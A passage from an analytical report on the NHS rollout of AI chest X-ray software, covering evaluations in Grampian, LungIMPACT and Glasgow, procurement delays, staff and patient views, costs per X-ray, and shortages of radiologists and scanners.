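SHTG put the annual software subscription at £66,200 and the cost of the coordinator, extra reporting and extra CT sessions at about £219,000. After small savings in GPs' time, the new pathway cost £3.59 more per patient than the old one.

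The choice of patients probably exaggerated the AI's benefit too. SHTG included people in the second group only if Annalise had flagged their X-ray. The 2019 group apparently had no such filter, so it would have included people whose tumours were faint or invisible on the X-ray. Those patients tend to wait longest, as they did in LungIMPACT. Leaving them out of one group shortens its average wait, even if nobody's treatment starts sooner.

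The end date may have had a similar effect. If the evaluators stopped counting after 12 months, a patient X-rayed in the last few weeks would have been included only if treatment started quickly. For 2019, they could include every patient, however long the wait.

The changes may still have worked, even though the result was inconclusive. Waits for treatment vary so much that a study would need about 260 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 7-day improvement, and Grampian's groups had 68 and 113.

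### How useless software can look successful

At the Royal Surrey County Hospital, four radiographers report about 95% of the 40,000 chest X-rays taken each year, according to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*. If one of them is ill or on leave, the backlog grows quickly.

A similar hospital might take 150 chest X-rays every working day. Its four radiographers can each report 40 a day, or 160 in total, so they normally keep up. If one is away for four weeks, the other three report 120 a day, which leaves 30 unreported each day and 600 by the end. When the fourth returns, a new X-ray waits nearly four working days.

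The missing radiographer returns in the same week that the hospital switches on an AI tool that does nothing. The team can again report 10 more X-rays a day than it receives, so it clears the backlog in 60 working days, or about three months. The hospital can now announce that reporting times have fallen from four days to same-day since it introduced AI. Both figures are correct, but times fell because the radiographer returned, and the hospital had taken its "before" figure in a month when it was short-staffed.

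If a hospital introduced AI software, hired a coordinator and reserved some CT slots, and its wait for a scan then fell from 10 days to 5, nobody could tell from those two figures how much each change had shortened the wait.

Suppose 20 hospitals install the same tool, and it has no effect on waits. Staffing and demand vary anyway, so waits get shorter at about ten of the hospitals and longer at the rest. If only the hospitals with shorter waits issue a press release, the public hears about ten successes and no failures.

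Nobody can say how much of this has happened in the NHS, but all the hospital figures above show improvements, and they come from only a handful of the places using the software. The people publishing them often had a stake in the result. NHS Grampian, for example, called its project a huge success in the same year that SHTG found the effect on treatment inconclusive. LungIMPACT's researchers, by contrast, registered their trial and published the results even though prioritisation had not speeded up diagnosis.

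Before-and-after comparisons will get harder to interpret as the rollout continues, because some trusts will presumably get the X-ray software at about the same time as one of the Department of Health and Social Care's 125 extra scanners.

The government could improve its evidence fairly cheaply by publishing monthly median reporting times for each of the 25 trusts, for a year before and after the software arrived, alongside the same figures for trusts that don't have it yet. A single bad month would then be easy to spot. If waits had fallen just as much in the trusts without AI, the software would be an unlikely explanation.

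### AI with a redesigned pathway

Despite their faults, the hospital comparisons cover what happens when a hospital also prepares to act on the AI's flags, which LungIMPACT did not.

Grampian did prepare, by speeding up the X-ray report, the CT scan and the CT report for the patients at highest risk, according to Cameron (2024), *Can an AI-driven decision aid reduce the time between chest X-rays*, an interim account from inside the health board. In the early results, the time from the X-ray to the CT report had fallen from 22 days to 10.3. Smith's later figure, for the full 12 months, was 10.1 days.

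Together with the results from Somerset and from Storey and colleagues, this is reasonable evidence that a hospital can get patients to a CT scan several days sooner by combining AI with a redesigned pathway. Grampian's gain in particular is too large to be explained by chance, though the choice of patients may have exaggerated it.

The evidence on treatment is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Grampian seems to have changed nothing after the scan except to report CT scans faster. If the scan came six days sooner and the other steps took as long as before, treatment should have started at least six days sooner, which fits the seven days SHTG measured.

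The AI could help by picking out which X-rays to prioritise, because a coordinator can't chase every chest X-ray in a region and a hospital can't hold a CT slot open for every patient who has one. Two Grampian radiologists worked with the supplier to set the software so that it flagged no more X-rays than staff could report urgently and follow up with a prompt CT scan. This setting lowered the software's sensitivity.

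Yet the software may not have been essential. In Woznitza and colleagues' earlier radioX trial, same-day reporting and scanning halved the median time to diagnosis without AI. In a summary for the public, SHTG (2024) attributed the faster scans in Grampian to AI "along with more staff and more scanning appointments".

None of these hospital comparisons measured the software's own contribution. To do that, researchers would need to give two groups of hospitals the same coordinators and reserved CT slots, but give the AI to only one group. A trust that installs the software without the extra staff and scanner time has little reason to expect Grampian's results.

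## Interviews and observation during the first rollout

Few English trusts have published figures as detailed as Grampian's. Most of the evidence on how they chose, installed and used the software comes from researchers who interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and read the paperwork.

### The national evaluation

A team from University College London, the Nuffield Trust (a health think tank) and the University of Cambridge evaluated the AI Diagnostic Fund for the NIHR. In the first phase, during 2024, they carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and training sessions, and analysed 166 documents, such as supplier scoring sheets and safety assessments. They covered ten imaging networks and looked more closely at six trusts in three of them. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, presented the main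 results in September 2025, and the full NIHR report followed in March 2026.

The team's publications differ on how many networks had funding. The 2025 paper gives 12, of which ten took part in the research. Of the other two, one had joined the fund late and one was having serious trouble installing the software, and neither felt it could spare the time. *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)*, the team's plan for the second phase (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), also gives 12. The NIHR report gives 11, with the same ten taking part, probably because it leaves out the network that joined late, though the researchers don't explain the difference.

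The absence of the struggling network matters more than the arithmetic. The evaluation probably makes the rollout look a little smoother than it was.

Interviews and observation are good for finding out why something happened. The people running a late project usually know which committee or computer system held it up, and an observer can check their account against what happens in meetings. But a radiologist's impression that reports have got faster doesn't show that they have, and a few dozen interviews can't establish how common an opinion is across 66 trusts. The researchers also chose interviewees who were directly involved in buying and installing the tools, including eleven who were leading the work for their networks. Ramsay and colleagues accept that they may have missed staff with less favourable views.

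### From tender to live use

The fund's £21 million averages about £320,000 for each of the 66 trusts. NHS England expected networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and trusts to start using the tools in December, but the three networks the researchers followed closely took much longer.

| | Contracts signed | Software in use |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
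| One network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Another network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| A third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Before bidding, suppliers had to get onto a national list of approved companies. They had to provide evidence of their cybersecurity, compliance with medical device rules and ability to install software at many hospitals. Sixteen suppliers then bid for contracts, and each network received between four and nine bids.

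Each network had a panel to score the bids, which included radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists, and sometimes experts in finance or purchasing. Quality counted for 40% to 80% of the marks and price for 20% to 50%. Most winning suppliers came top for quality but did less well on price, and at least one ranked seventh on price. Every panel also had to consider equality between groups of patients. Interviewees said this rarely changed the outcome, and some called it "box-ticking".

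Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent them large amounts of technical material, but little of it was about the computer systems their own hospitals used. Panel members thought a demonstration on those systems would have helped.

All the networks in the study then received queries about the results from unsuccessful suppliers, ranging from polite requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. Several network staff had never dealt with anything like it.

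The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts. Some asked one trust to negotiate a contract that the others would adopt, while in other networks every trust signed its own. This added several weeks.

Each trust then had to approve the software's clinical safety and its use of patient data. Staff wrote procedures for using it and logged possible hazards. Trusts had their own forms and committees, and many couldn't or wouldn't accept paperwork in another trust's format, so staff repeated much of the work for the same product. Some committees didn't meet often. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to go through the hazards, and approval came faster.

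Technicians meanwhile connected the software to the hospital's image archive and to the system that manages radiology requests and reports. One network's trusts already shared an archive, so technicians did not have to repeat the work at each site. Another network used the programme to move its trusts onto a common archive, which delayed the installation but may make the next AI tool easier to install. Teams tested the connection on old X-rays, and some trusts ran the software in shadow mode before letting clinicians use it.

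Eight networks planned to train a few "super users" who would then teach their colleagues. In the sessions researchers observed, the supplier's staff explained how to read the marks on the image and record agreement or disagreement. Clinicians were supposed to make their own assessment before looking at the AI's findings.

One trust realised it couldn't limit the software to trained staff, because it didn't control access to its imaging system person by person, so it decided to keep a training log. Staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often. Some staff who attended training still lacked confidence and wanted practice cases.

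The first trusts went live in April 2024 according to the NIHR report, or in May according to the 2025 paper. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, and by June 2025, 43 were.

### Why it took so long

Very little of the delay came from the AI itself. NHS England had allowed about a month between signing a contract and using the software. In the three networks above, the first trust went live two to six months after signing, and most of that time went on approvals, connections and training that any new clinical software would need.

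Connecting one hospital to the AI software can be fairly easy. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports that a systems designer at one LungIMPACT site described it as no more problematic than many other IT projects. The software sent back a one for an abnormal X-ray and a zero for a normal one, and the hospital added a column to its worklist to show the result. The national programme had to connect dozens of trusts with different systems and committees.

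It also asked them to do it in winter, when hospitals are busiest. Trusts with a dedicated project manager coped better because someone had time to arrange meetings and chase approvals. Elsewhere, clinicians and network staff did this alongside their normal work. Interviewees in six networks mentioned the value of a clinical champion, a respected colleague who understood AI and could persuade others to make time for it. Networks that already had good relationships with their trusts found it easier to recruit the right people. Networks also shared documents at weekly national meetings, so some didn't have to start from scratch.

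NHS England released the money only after trusts had supplied baseline figures. Eight of the 11 networks had submitted these figures when the evaluators examined them, and the data on cancer outcomes were particularly incomplete.

Some networks were also standardising their reporting codes or reorganising their reporting services while preparing for the AI. According to Ramsay and colleagues, some of these changes were reducing backlogs and reporting times before the software was in use.

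### What the networks chose

Networks with the same funding bought software for quite different purposes.

| Choice | Networks, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Type of scan | X-ray 9, CT 1 |
| Look for signs of lung cancer | 9 |
| Prioritise urgent scans | 8 |
| Look for other conditions, such as infections or a collapsed lung | 6 |
| Check the position of feeding and breathing tubes | 5 |
| Look for fractures | 3 |
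| Supplier | "A" 6, "B" 3, not yet decided 1 |
| Staff who read the scans | Radiologists and radiographers 7, radiologists only 1, all clinical staff 1, not reported 1 |

The choices often reflected local problems. Prioritisation appealed to trusts with long queues, and tube checking to trusts where misplaced feeding tubes had caused safety incidents. Leeds Teaching Hospitals, which received the software through the Yorkshire network, wanted a broad "second pair of eyes". Healthcare Management's *AI chest x-ray software to speed up diagnosis and boost care* reports that the tool it covers can identify up to 85 findings, including signs of cancer, infections and misplaced tubes.

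Two suppliers won all nine of the settled contracts in these ten networks. The researchers also interviewed a third supplier that was working for one of the two missing networks, so the first two didn't win every contract the fund paid for. The evaluation doesn't name any of the three. With so few suppliers, a fault in one product or the failure of one company could affect many trusts at once.

Eight networks chose prioritisation before Woznitza and colleagues advised against it for GP patients. Networks that also use prioritisation for emergency or hospital patients can't assume that it fails for those patients too.

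Prioritisation also undermines the rule that clinicians should make their own assessment before looking at the AI's. One network's software labelled X-rays "critical", "high" or "standard" so that staff would report the critical ones first. A radiologist who opens an X-ray from the top of the reporting list already knows the software found something, even if its marks on the image are hidden.

### The rollout in 2026

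By July 2026, NHS England counted 64 trusts using the tools. The figure appeared in a Civil Service World article, written by the consultancy KPMG, about an interview with NHS England's Rob Dale. The fund had aimed for 40 to 50 trusts, so it reached more than planned, but much later. Nobody seems to have explained publicly why this figure is lower than the evaluators' 66.

Dale is also clearer than the June press release about the government's claim on reporting times. By his figures, the average fell from about eight days to four for abnormal X-rays and from five days to four for all X-rays. This makes the overall improvement look much smaller, at one day.

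The two sets of figures are compatible. If a quarter of the X-rays were abnormal, and the normal ones took four days both before and after, the overall average would have fallen from five days to four. In that case, abnormal X-rays now take as long as normal ones, which is slightly disappointing because the software is supposed to put them first. They may take longer to report because radiologists ask colleagues for a second opinion.

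The article's figure of 3.2 million X-rays reviewed with AI is harder to reconcile with the UK government's claim, made a month earlier, of more than 4 million patients. There should be fewer patients than X-rays, because some people have several. Dale's figure may have been a few months old, or the government may have included people who had CT scans.

There is no published count of the trusts that have gone live since the June pledge. Roughly 60 to 70 trusts still need the software, depending on whether specialist hospitals are included. The first round took 37 months from the fund's announcement in June 2023 to Dale's count of 64. If the second round takes as long, it will finish in July 2029, which would probably just meet the government's deadline.

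The rollout to the remaining trusts could go faster, since they can copy documents and avoid known mistakes. It could also go slower, because the first round went to networks that had applied for the money, and the trusts left until last may have weaker IT systems or less interest in AI.

### What staff thought of the tools

The first phase of the national evaluation ended too early to cover much everyday use. Two smaller interview studies, each attached to a trial of qXR, provide some of the missing evidence.

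For the LungIMPACT study, Stavropoulou and colleagues carried out 34 interviews with hospital staff at five sites, 11 before the software arrived and 23 afterwards. They also interviewed seven people from the company that made it. In Glasgow, Steel and colleagues interviewed 16 staff before the RADICAL trial began using the software and 14 of the same people at least five months later. Interviewing the same people twice helps show which worries faded and which grew worse with experience.

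Staff in both studies mostly liked the idea of using the software as a second check on X-rays. A LungIMPACT radiologist pointed out that software, unlike people, doesn't get interrupted by phone calls or start thinking about lunch while reading an X-ray. Hardly anyone wanted it to report X-rays without a clinician. Staff in Glasgow also found it easy to use.

Three of the seven Glasgow radiologists interviewed after the software arrived had no confidence in its ability to detect signs of lung cancer. One had found several cancers that it missed. The people who reported on the most X-rays tended to be the most doubtful, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes or because they needed less help.

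False alarms were the most common complaint. Before the trial, Glasgow staff expected the software to flag too much and were willing to accept this, since a false alarm is better than a missed cancer. Afterwards, few found the number acceptable. One radiologist estimated that more than 90% of the flags showed nothing significant. Such a high rate is normal when the disease is rare, but checking the flags is still tiring.

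Three of the radiologists who regularly reported X-rays said that the software slowed them down. One guessed that it might reduce a week's work from 1,500 X-rays to 1,400, or by about 7%. Another was frustrated that it couldn't look at a patient's earlier X-rays, which most patients had. These are individual estimates, and most of the Glasgow staff noticed little or no effect on their workload. But they suggest that AI may not save reporting time, particularly for the fastest and most experienced readers.

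The interviews also offer some evidence of over-reliance. At the LungIMPACT sites, radiographers tended to go along with the software when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm. They were responsible for the report and didn't want to have overruled a correct warning. In Glasgow, a radiologist had seen a couple of colleagues arrange CT scans because of the software's result without spending enough time on the X-ray themselves. Another radiologist had started asking for second opinions on X-rays of young people that they would previously have called normal.

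Clinicians in LungIMPACT often disagreed with the software, so they were not following it blindly. But a single department could see both deference and disagreement. A radiographer might feel obliged to act when the software flagged a possible tumour but ignore a flagged heart that was only slightly enlarged, and some staff are more cautious than others. Interviews can't show how often the software made a report worse.

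Staff also worried about how the software would affect trainees. Some thought it would reassure junior doctors while they learned, and others thought it would stop them from developing their own judgement. A radiologist who has worked with AI from the start may find it hard to overrule. Nobody in these studies had used the tools for long enough to know whether either would happen.

Legal responsibility was a major concern before the software arrived. LungIMPACT staff wanted to know whether the doctor or the hospital would be liable if the AI contributed to a wrong diagnosis, and one complained about overlapping and outdated guidance from several national bodies. In Glasgow this worry faded, and radiologists became comfortable overruling the software because they knew the patient's history, which the software did not have.

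How useful staff found the AI depended on the hospital. One LungIMPACT department had 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT scans after a suspicious X-ray, so its staff expected little benefit. Elsewhere, a radiologist compared fitting in same-day scans to squeezing a balloon, because each one delayed someone else's scan.

The positive comments in both studies should be treated with some caution, because the people with the strongest objections are largely missing. The lead researcher at each LungIMPACT hospital passed on the invitation to take part, and some participants then recommended colleagues. Two hospitals had planned to join the trial but dropped out, and the researchers didn't have permission to ask why. Some Glasgow staff refused to use the software, but only one of them agreed to an interview.

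### What patients knew and wanted

Only one of the ten networks in the national evaluation planned to tell patients directly that AI would analyse their scans, and it hadn't decided how. Three planned posters or leaflets, one would rely on the media and its communications team, and one would explain if a patient asked. Two had no plans to tell patients, and the plans of the other two weren't recorded.

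Trusts had no formal duty to tell patients about the AI, because the tools were approved medical devices, patients' data were used for the same purpose as before, and the AI was not supposed to influence clinical decisions. The last reason is weak, since a tool that never influenced a decision would be a waste of money. Some staff compared the software to a new scanner, which hospitals don't ask patients to approve either.

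Dale said that NHS England had left the decision to each trust. Some trusts put up posters, and others mention the AI when they take the X-ray. He thought patients should always be able to find the information, but that hospitals needn't announce every use of AI. He said some patients had responded that they thought the NHS was already doing it.

None of the eight patients in the Glasgow study knew that software had analysed their X-ray until they received a letter about the research. They didn't think the hospital had needed to tell them. They were more concerned that GPs should warn people they might be called back quickly for a CT scan.

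That warning mattered because some patients now heard about the scan in a phone call from administrative staff. Before the trial, one worker said such calls would terrify people. One radiographer said that about 10% of patients rang back in a panic early on. These return calls became less frequent after the health board reminded GPs to prepare patients for a possible scan. Another administrator estimated having phoned 20 people, only one of whom asked a question that needed a clinician. Patients said they would rather have a few anxious days and a quick scan than weeks of uncertainty.

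The Glasgow patients also wanted the software to be better than a human, but didn't want it to work alone. These wishes can be compatible, because a patient can want the most accurate tool and still want a person to take responsibility for the result.

The LungIMPACT researchers held three focus groups with 14 patients and carers, most of whom had experience of lung cancer. The participants too preferred a human to make the decisions and, above all, to deliver bad news. One man asked, "So when it makes a mistake, how will you know it's made a mistake?" Several thought the worst delays, which AI can't shorten, came before the X-ray, when a GP dismissed their symptoms.

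These focus groups are better evidence of attitudes to AI than of experience with it. The participants' diagnoses dated from 2005 to 2022, before LungIMPACT began. In Glasgow, the software had analysed all eight participants' X-rays, but two had lung cancer and the other six had received a normal result. Nobody in the groups had been sent for a CT scan that turned out to be clear. Some such patients had been interested in taking part but felt too unwell. Their absence is a serious gap because they bear most of the burden of a false alarm.

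### The second phase of the national evaluation

The national evaluators planned to study the tools in everyday use during 2025. In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) set out to learn how trusts were using AI, how it affected care, what it cost, and what staff and patients experienced. They also wanted to draw lessons for later rollouts.

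The team planned to study three trusts in depth and up to nine others in less detail. In the three main trusts, it hoped to interview up to 32 staff and 18 patients or carers, observe up to 30 meetings and analyse the hospitals' own data. An economic model would estimate the costs. Unlike the first phase, this one could compare staff's views of the software with changes in reporting times.

The team expected to report by the end of February 2026. On 16 March, three of its members gave the main results in a Nuffield Trust interview, *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). They were still writing the papers then, and the detailed results don't seem to have appeared since.

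Where the team could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Hospitals were also more likely to report images of suspected cancers within 24 hours than less urgent images. These results are encouraging but not enough to judge the software. The 90% refers to suspicious images, not confirmed cancers, and is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless images the AI also prioritised. Hospitals may also have reported suspicious X-rays faster than others before they had AI.

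With AI, the number of people sent for further care rose at some trusts and fell at others. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that backlogs, staffing and changes trusts made to reduce the risks of using AI might explain it. Results were better where CT scanning had no major capacity problems, which fits what the LungIMPACT staff had predicted.

Staff and patients were positive overall. Angus Ramsay, who led the evaluation, said this surprised him most, because he had expected some people to feel the software was encroaching on their work. Both groups wanted strong monitoring if AI ever reported X-rays on its own.

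Many trusts would struggle to measure the software's effects. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, who worked on the data, was surprised by how poorly equipped they were to do so, and that NHS England apparently hadn't considered this when choosing which sites to fund. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. The government could reduce both risks in the next round by asking trusts to show, before it pays them, that they can track their results and manage without their supplier.

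## Costs, staff, scanners and waiting times

The government has said how much it will spend on the next round of chest X-ray software, but not what the money will buy. The benefit also depends on whether hospitals have enough radiologists, scanners and clinic appointments to act on what the software finds.

### What the £20 million buys

A trust that wants the software needs a licence, technicians to connect it to the hospital's systems, and staff time for safety checks, training and measuring results. The UK government hasn't published how it will divide the £20 million among these costs. It also hasn't said whether trusts that already have the software can use the money to renew their contracts. In its announcement, the government said the technology was available in half of trusts and promised to extend it to the rest, which suggests that most of the money is for trusts that don't yet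 have it.

In 2025 Merron told Parliament that all spending after the 2025 to 2026 financial year would depend on the Spending Review. Trusts that signed contracts in 2024 therefore seem to have had no national promise of money to renew them.

The cancer plan said the rollout would use capital funding, which in the NHS normally pays for buildings and equipment. Salaries and most annual subscriptions come from day-to-day budgets. If all of the new £20 million is capital, trusts may have to pay some of the running costs themselves.

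Ramsay and colleagues list the costs of integration and monitoring among the barriers in the first round. Kevin Herbert, who worked on the evaluation's costs, told the Nuffield Trust that set-up costs were "quite modest" for a radiology department. But trusts had to reconstruct those costs afterwards, which left notable gaps in the figures. Some clinicians and IT specialists left their usual duties entirely to run the project, and in some cases a lack of specialist staff delayed the launch. When a radiologist spends a week on safety paperwork, the hospital loses a week of reporting that doesn't appear on the supplier's invoice.

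Split equally, the funding would give each new trust about £286,000. At NHS Grampian's price of £66,200 a year, a three-year subscription would cost about £199,000. The remaining £87,000 would pay for less than five months of the coordinator, extra reporting and extra CT sessions that Grampian bought with the software. Prices in England may be quite different, but the money looks like enough for software and some installation, not for a redesigned pathway.

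### About £1.90 per X-ray

Another way to judge the sum is to divide it by the number of X-rays. If the new money serves half of England's 7 million chest X-rays a year for three years, it comes to about £1.90 for each of 10.5 million X-rays. This figure changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | X-rays covered | Money per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 7 million a year, for three years | 10.5 million | £1.90 |
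| Half of 8 million a year, for three years | 12 million | £1.67 |
| All 7 million a year, for three years, including trusts that already have AI | 21 million | £0.95 |
| Half of 7 million a year, for 18 months on average because trusts join gradually | 5.25 million | £3.81 |

The 8 million in the second row comes from Bramley and colleagues, who give a higher national total than the government does.

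The figure of "half" is also uncertain, because about half of trusts have the software but Civil Service World reports that it supports only a third of chest X-rays. One likely reason is that some trusts don't use it on every image. Of the ten networks in the national evaluation, three planned to analyse all scans, two planned to analyse only non-urgent scans from GPs and outpatient clinics, and one only scans of people over 40. Most of the others excluded children.

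On the same basis, the first round provided more money per X-ray: £3, if its £21 million pays for a third of England's chest X-rays for three years. The new trusts might need less because they can reuse documents and perhaps negotiate lower prices, or they may have to contribute more of their own money.

Few published costs can be compared with £1.90. The closest is SHTG's estimate that Grampian's new pathway cost £3.59 more per patient, including staff and scanner time. The software made up less than a quarter of the pathway's added costs before savings, so its share was roughly 85p. By that comparison, £1.90 looks adequate for a licence. The prices English trusts pay are secret, because they are commercially sensitive and the national evaluators agreed to publish only averages.

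### What the economic models found

Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as less than one. A treatment that costs £10,000 more than the alternative and gains half a QALY costs £20,000 per QALY. NICE compares this cost per QALY with the amount the NHS is usually prepared to pay for one.

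NICE has never had a usable figure for chest X-ray AI. Colquitt, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images*, set out the evidence behind NICE's 2023 assessment. They used prices from five companies to calculate what the software would add to the cost of an X-ray. But they had no reliable evidence on how many cancers the software would find in GP patients, so they could only design a theoretical model and describe the data it would need.

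Ramsay and colleagues describe a decision tree in their plan for the second phase of the national evaluation. This model divides patients into branches and adds up the costs and health outcomes in each branch over the rest of the patients' lives.

- If the X-ray reading correctly identifies a cancer, the patient has further tests and then treatment or palliative care, depending on the stage.
- If it raises a false alarm, the patient has the tests and a specialist team's review before the hospital discharges them. The model counts the cost and a small loss of quality of life.
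- If it misses a cancer, the patient comes back later through a GP or the emergency department, by which time the cancer has progressed.

The last branch matters most, because it counts every extra cancer the software helps to catch as a benefit. This assumption is plausible, but the Leeds patients whose first X-ray report missed their cancer didn't have worse survival than the others. On the other hand, the model covers only lung cancer, so it excludes any benefit from finding collapsed lungs or misplaced feeding tubes, which some networks bought the software to detect.

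Herbert said that overall costs were lower and health outcomes better with AI, which he called "an almost ideal situation". He also said that the gain in QALYs was negligible, though consistent across the team's analyses.

The software could be worth buying even if the average gain is tiny, because it costs so little per person. If a QALY is worth £25,000, software that costs £1.90 per X-ray has to give the average patient only about 40 minutes of healthy life. That gain would come from the few patients who gain months, since most would gain nothing.

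The lower costs are less certain because they come from a comparison with the period just before each trust started using the software. Some networks were already reducing their backlogs before they had AI, so the comparison has the same weakness as the hospitals' own before-and-after figures. The team also planned to include data from trusts without AI, but warned that it couldn't account for other measures those trusts were taking to reduce their backlogs. Until the detailed results are published, nobody outside the team can check where the saving came from.

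AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* describes a review of 31 studies of AI in radiology, nearly all of which found the tools cost-effective. Fewer than half of the studies counted the cost of adopting the tools, and only one followed long-term outcomes. *Cost-effectiveness of radiologist reading of chest CT scans assisted by software* (2026) is one exception to the favourable results. It used a decision tree to assess AI that finds nodules on CT scans, and found that a radiologist working without the AI was the better choice for patients with symptoms.

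LungIMPACT should eventually provide costs from a randomised trial. Woznitza and colleagues said they would publish a detailed economic evaluation separately, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet. They have already described the costs of prioritisation as "considerable and avoidable", since it didn't speed up diagnosis. That judgement applies to reordering the queue, so a hospital that buys the software as a second reader would save only the added cost of the prioritisation feature by leaving it out.

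### What would make the software worth buying

The software's value for money as a second reader depends largely on the time it saves per report, the number of extra CT scans it causes and the number of cancers it helps to find earlier. A rough calculation for 10,000 X-rays shows how much each factor matters.

At a price of £1.90 per X-ray, the software would have to save a consultant radiologist about 95 seconds on each one to pay for itself through time alone. That assumes a consultant's time costs roughly £1.20 a minute. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, £362 million would pay the salaries of more than 3,000 consultant radiologists, or about £120,000 each. One Glasgow radiologist put a week's work at 1,500 X-rays, which in a 40-hour week leaves 96 seconds for each, so the software would have to do almost all of that radiologist's work. Radiographers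 earn less, so saving their time would save less money.

The number of extra scans depends on how clinicians respond to false flags. At the Greater Manchester settings, 10,000 X-rays would produce about 2,080 false flags. If clinicians ordered a CT scan after one in ten of these, and each scan cost £100, the 208 extra scans would cost about £20,800.

In LungIMPACT, qXR flagged 53 X-rays that showed cancer but that the clinician had reported as normal, out of 93,326 X-rays in total, or nearly 6 per 10,000. If clinicians could learn to act on half of those flags, they would follow up nearly 3 more cancers per 10,000 X-rays.

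| Input | Assumption | Result for 10,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Software | £1.90 per X-ray | Costs £19,000 |
| Reading time | 10 seconds saved per X-ray | Saves £2,000 |
| Extra CT scans | One for every ten false flags, at £100 each | Costs £20,800 |
| Cancers found earlier | Half of the flags that clinicians now dismiss | 3 patients |

The net cost is about £38,000. To justify that at £25,000 per QALY, those three patients would together have to gain about 1.5 years of healthy life, or six months each. If the false flags caused no extra scans, each patient would need to gain less than three months.

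Six months is possible for someone whose cancer is still curable, but unlikely for someone whose cancer has already spread. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the cost of following up harmless nodules and the difference in price between treating early and late cancer. But it suggests that restraint in ordering scans would matter more than a cheaper licence. It also suggests that the software's value depends heavily on how much patients gain when AI catches a cancer that a clinician would have missed, which no trial has measured.

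Software can be good value for the NHS and still leave a hospital's radiology department short of money. The department pays for the licence and the scans, while any savings from treating cancer earlier may go to another department's budget years later.

### Too few radiologists

The shortage of radiologists is one of the main arguments for the software. In 2025 the UK had 32% fewer consultant radiologists than the Royal College of Radiologists estimates it needed. *UK radiology workforce gap widens* puts the shortfall at more than 2,300 full-time doctors and reports a forecast that it will reach 40% by 2030. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*, the UK has 10.3 radiologists (including trainees) per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 12.8 across the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

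Demand for complex scans rose by 9% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of radiologists rose by only 4.3%. Money is part of the problem, since 38% of radiology departments had a recruitment freeze during 2025, twice as many as the year before.

Hospitals fill the gap by paying for temporary help. They spent the £362 million in 2025 on outside reporting companies, extra shifts and locums (temporary doctors), and the college points out that the same money would have paid for more consultants than the NHS is missing. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that £241 million of it went to private companies that read scans remotely, double the amount in 2021. Even so, nearly a million scan results in England took more than a month.

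The AI money is small next to these sums. The £20 million is spread over three years, so it comes to less than £7 million a year, or under 2% of what the NHS across the UK spends on temporary reporting. The software could easily pay for itself if it cut that bill by a few per cent. But a clinician still has to report every X-ray, and only one in five radiology departments told the college that AI of any kind had reduced their workload.

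The shortage is also uneven, at 43% in small acute hospitals and 30% in teaching hospitals. In England it is worst in the North East and the West Midlands, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology and Clinical Oncology Workforce Censuses* (2026). Small hospitals might therefore gain the most from a tool that puts urgent X-rays first, but they have the fewest people to spare for installing it.

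More radiologists wouldn't remove every delay after the X-ray. Patients who need radiotherapy or drug treatment also need a clinical oncologist, and the average shortfall of clinical oncologists is 22% in deprived areas of England and 11% in less deprived ones. Lung cancer is more common in deprived areas, where more people smoke, so the patients who most need shorter waits after the X-ray may live where those waits are hardest to shorten.

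### More scanners, but how many for lungs?

In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT scan was 15 days, according to national figures that Woznitza and colleagues cite. That was five times the 72-hour limit for suspected lung cancer, and faster X-ray reports wouldn't have shortened the wait. The national figure probably includes less urgent scans. In LungIMPACT, cancer patients whose X-rays both the clinician and qXR had found abnormal waited a median of 8 days, which is still over the limit.

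Extra scanners address this wait more directly than X-ray software does. The Department of Health and Social Care counted 125 more CT and MRI scanners in March 2026 than in March 2024. Of these, 107 went to community diagnostic centres, which offer tests outside the main hospitals. The centres carried out nearly 2.2 million CT and MRI scans in the year to March 2026, a million more than in the year to March 2024.

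The comparison covers only the centres, so some of those million scans may have moved there from hospitals. But every month of 2026 up to the announcement had set a record for NHS diagnostic tests, so probably much of the growth is real.

It is unclear how much of this helps people with suspected lung cancer, because the department didn't separate CT from MRI. These patients need CT first. Doctors use MRI later for some of them, for example to check whether the cancer has spread to the brain.

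The department also claims that AI software that builds a clear MRI image from less data lets hospitals do 14% more scans on average. The software is now in 54% of compatible MRI scanners, and a full rollout would allow up to 162,000 more checks a year. This is a more straightforward use of AI than reading chest X-rays, because shorter scans free up appointments even if the diagnostic pathway stays the same. But the software doesn't add CT appointments, and staff still have to report the extra MRI scans. If the NHS adds scanners faster than radiologists, patients may be scanned sooner but wait longer for their results.

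In the national evaluation, results were better at trusts without major CT problems, which gives some support to putting scanners first. But Chris Sherlaw-Johnson told the Nuffield Trust that a trust which copes well today might want the software to protect against rising demand. That is reasonable if reporting is the step most likely to fall behind, but less so if the queue for CT is already longer than the queue for reporting.

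### What the 62-day figure can show

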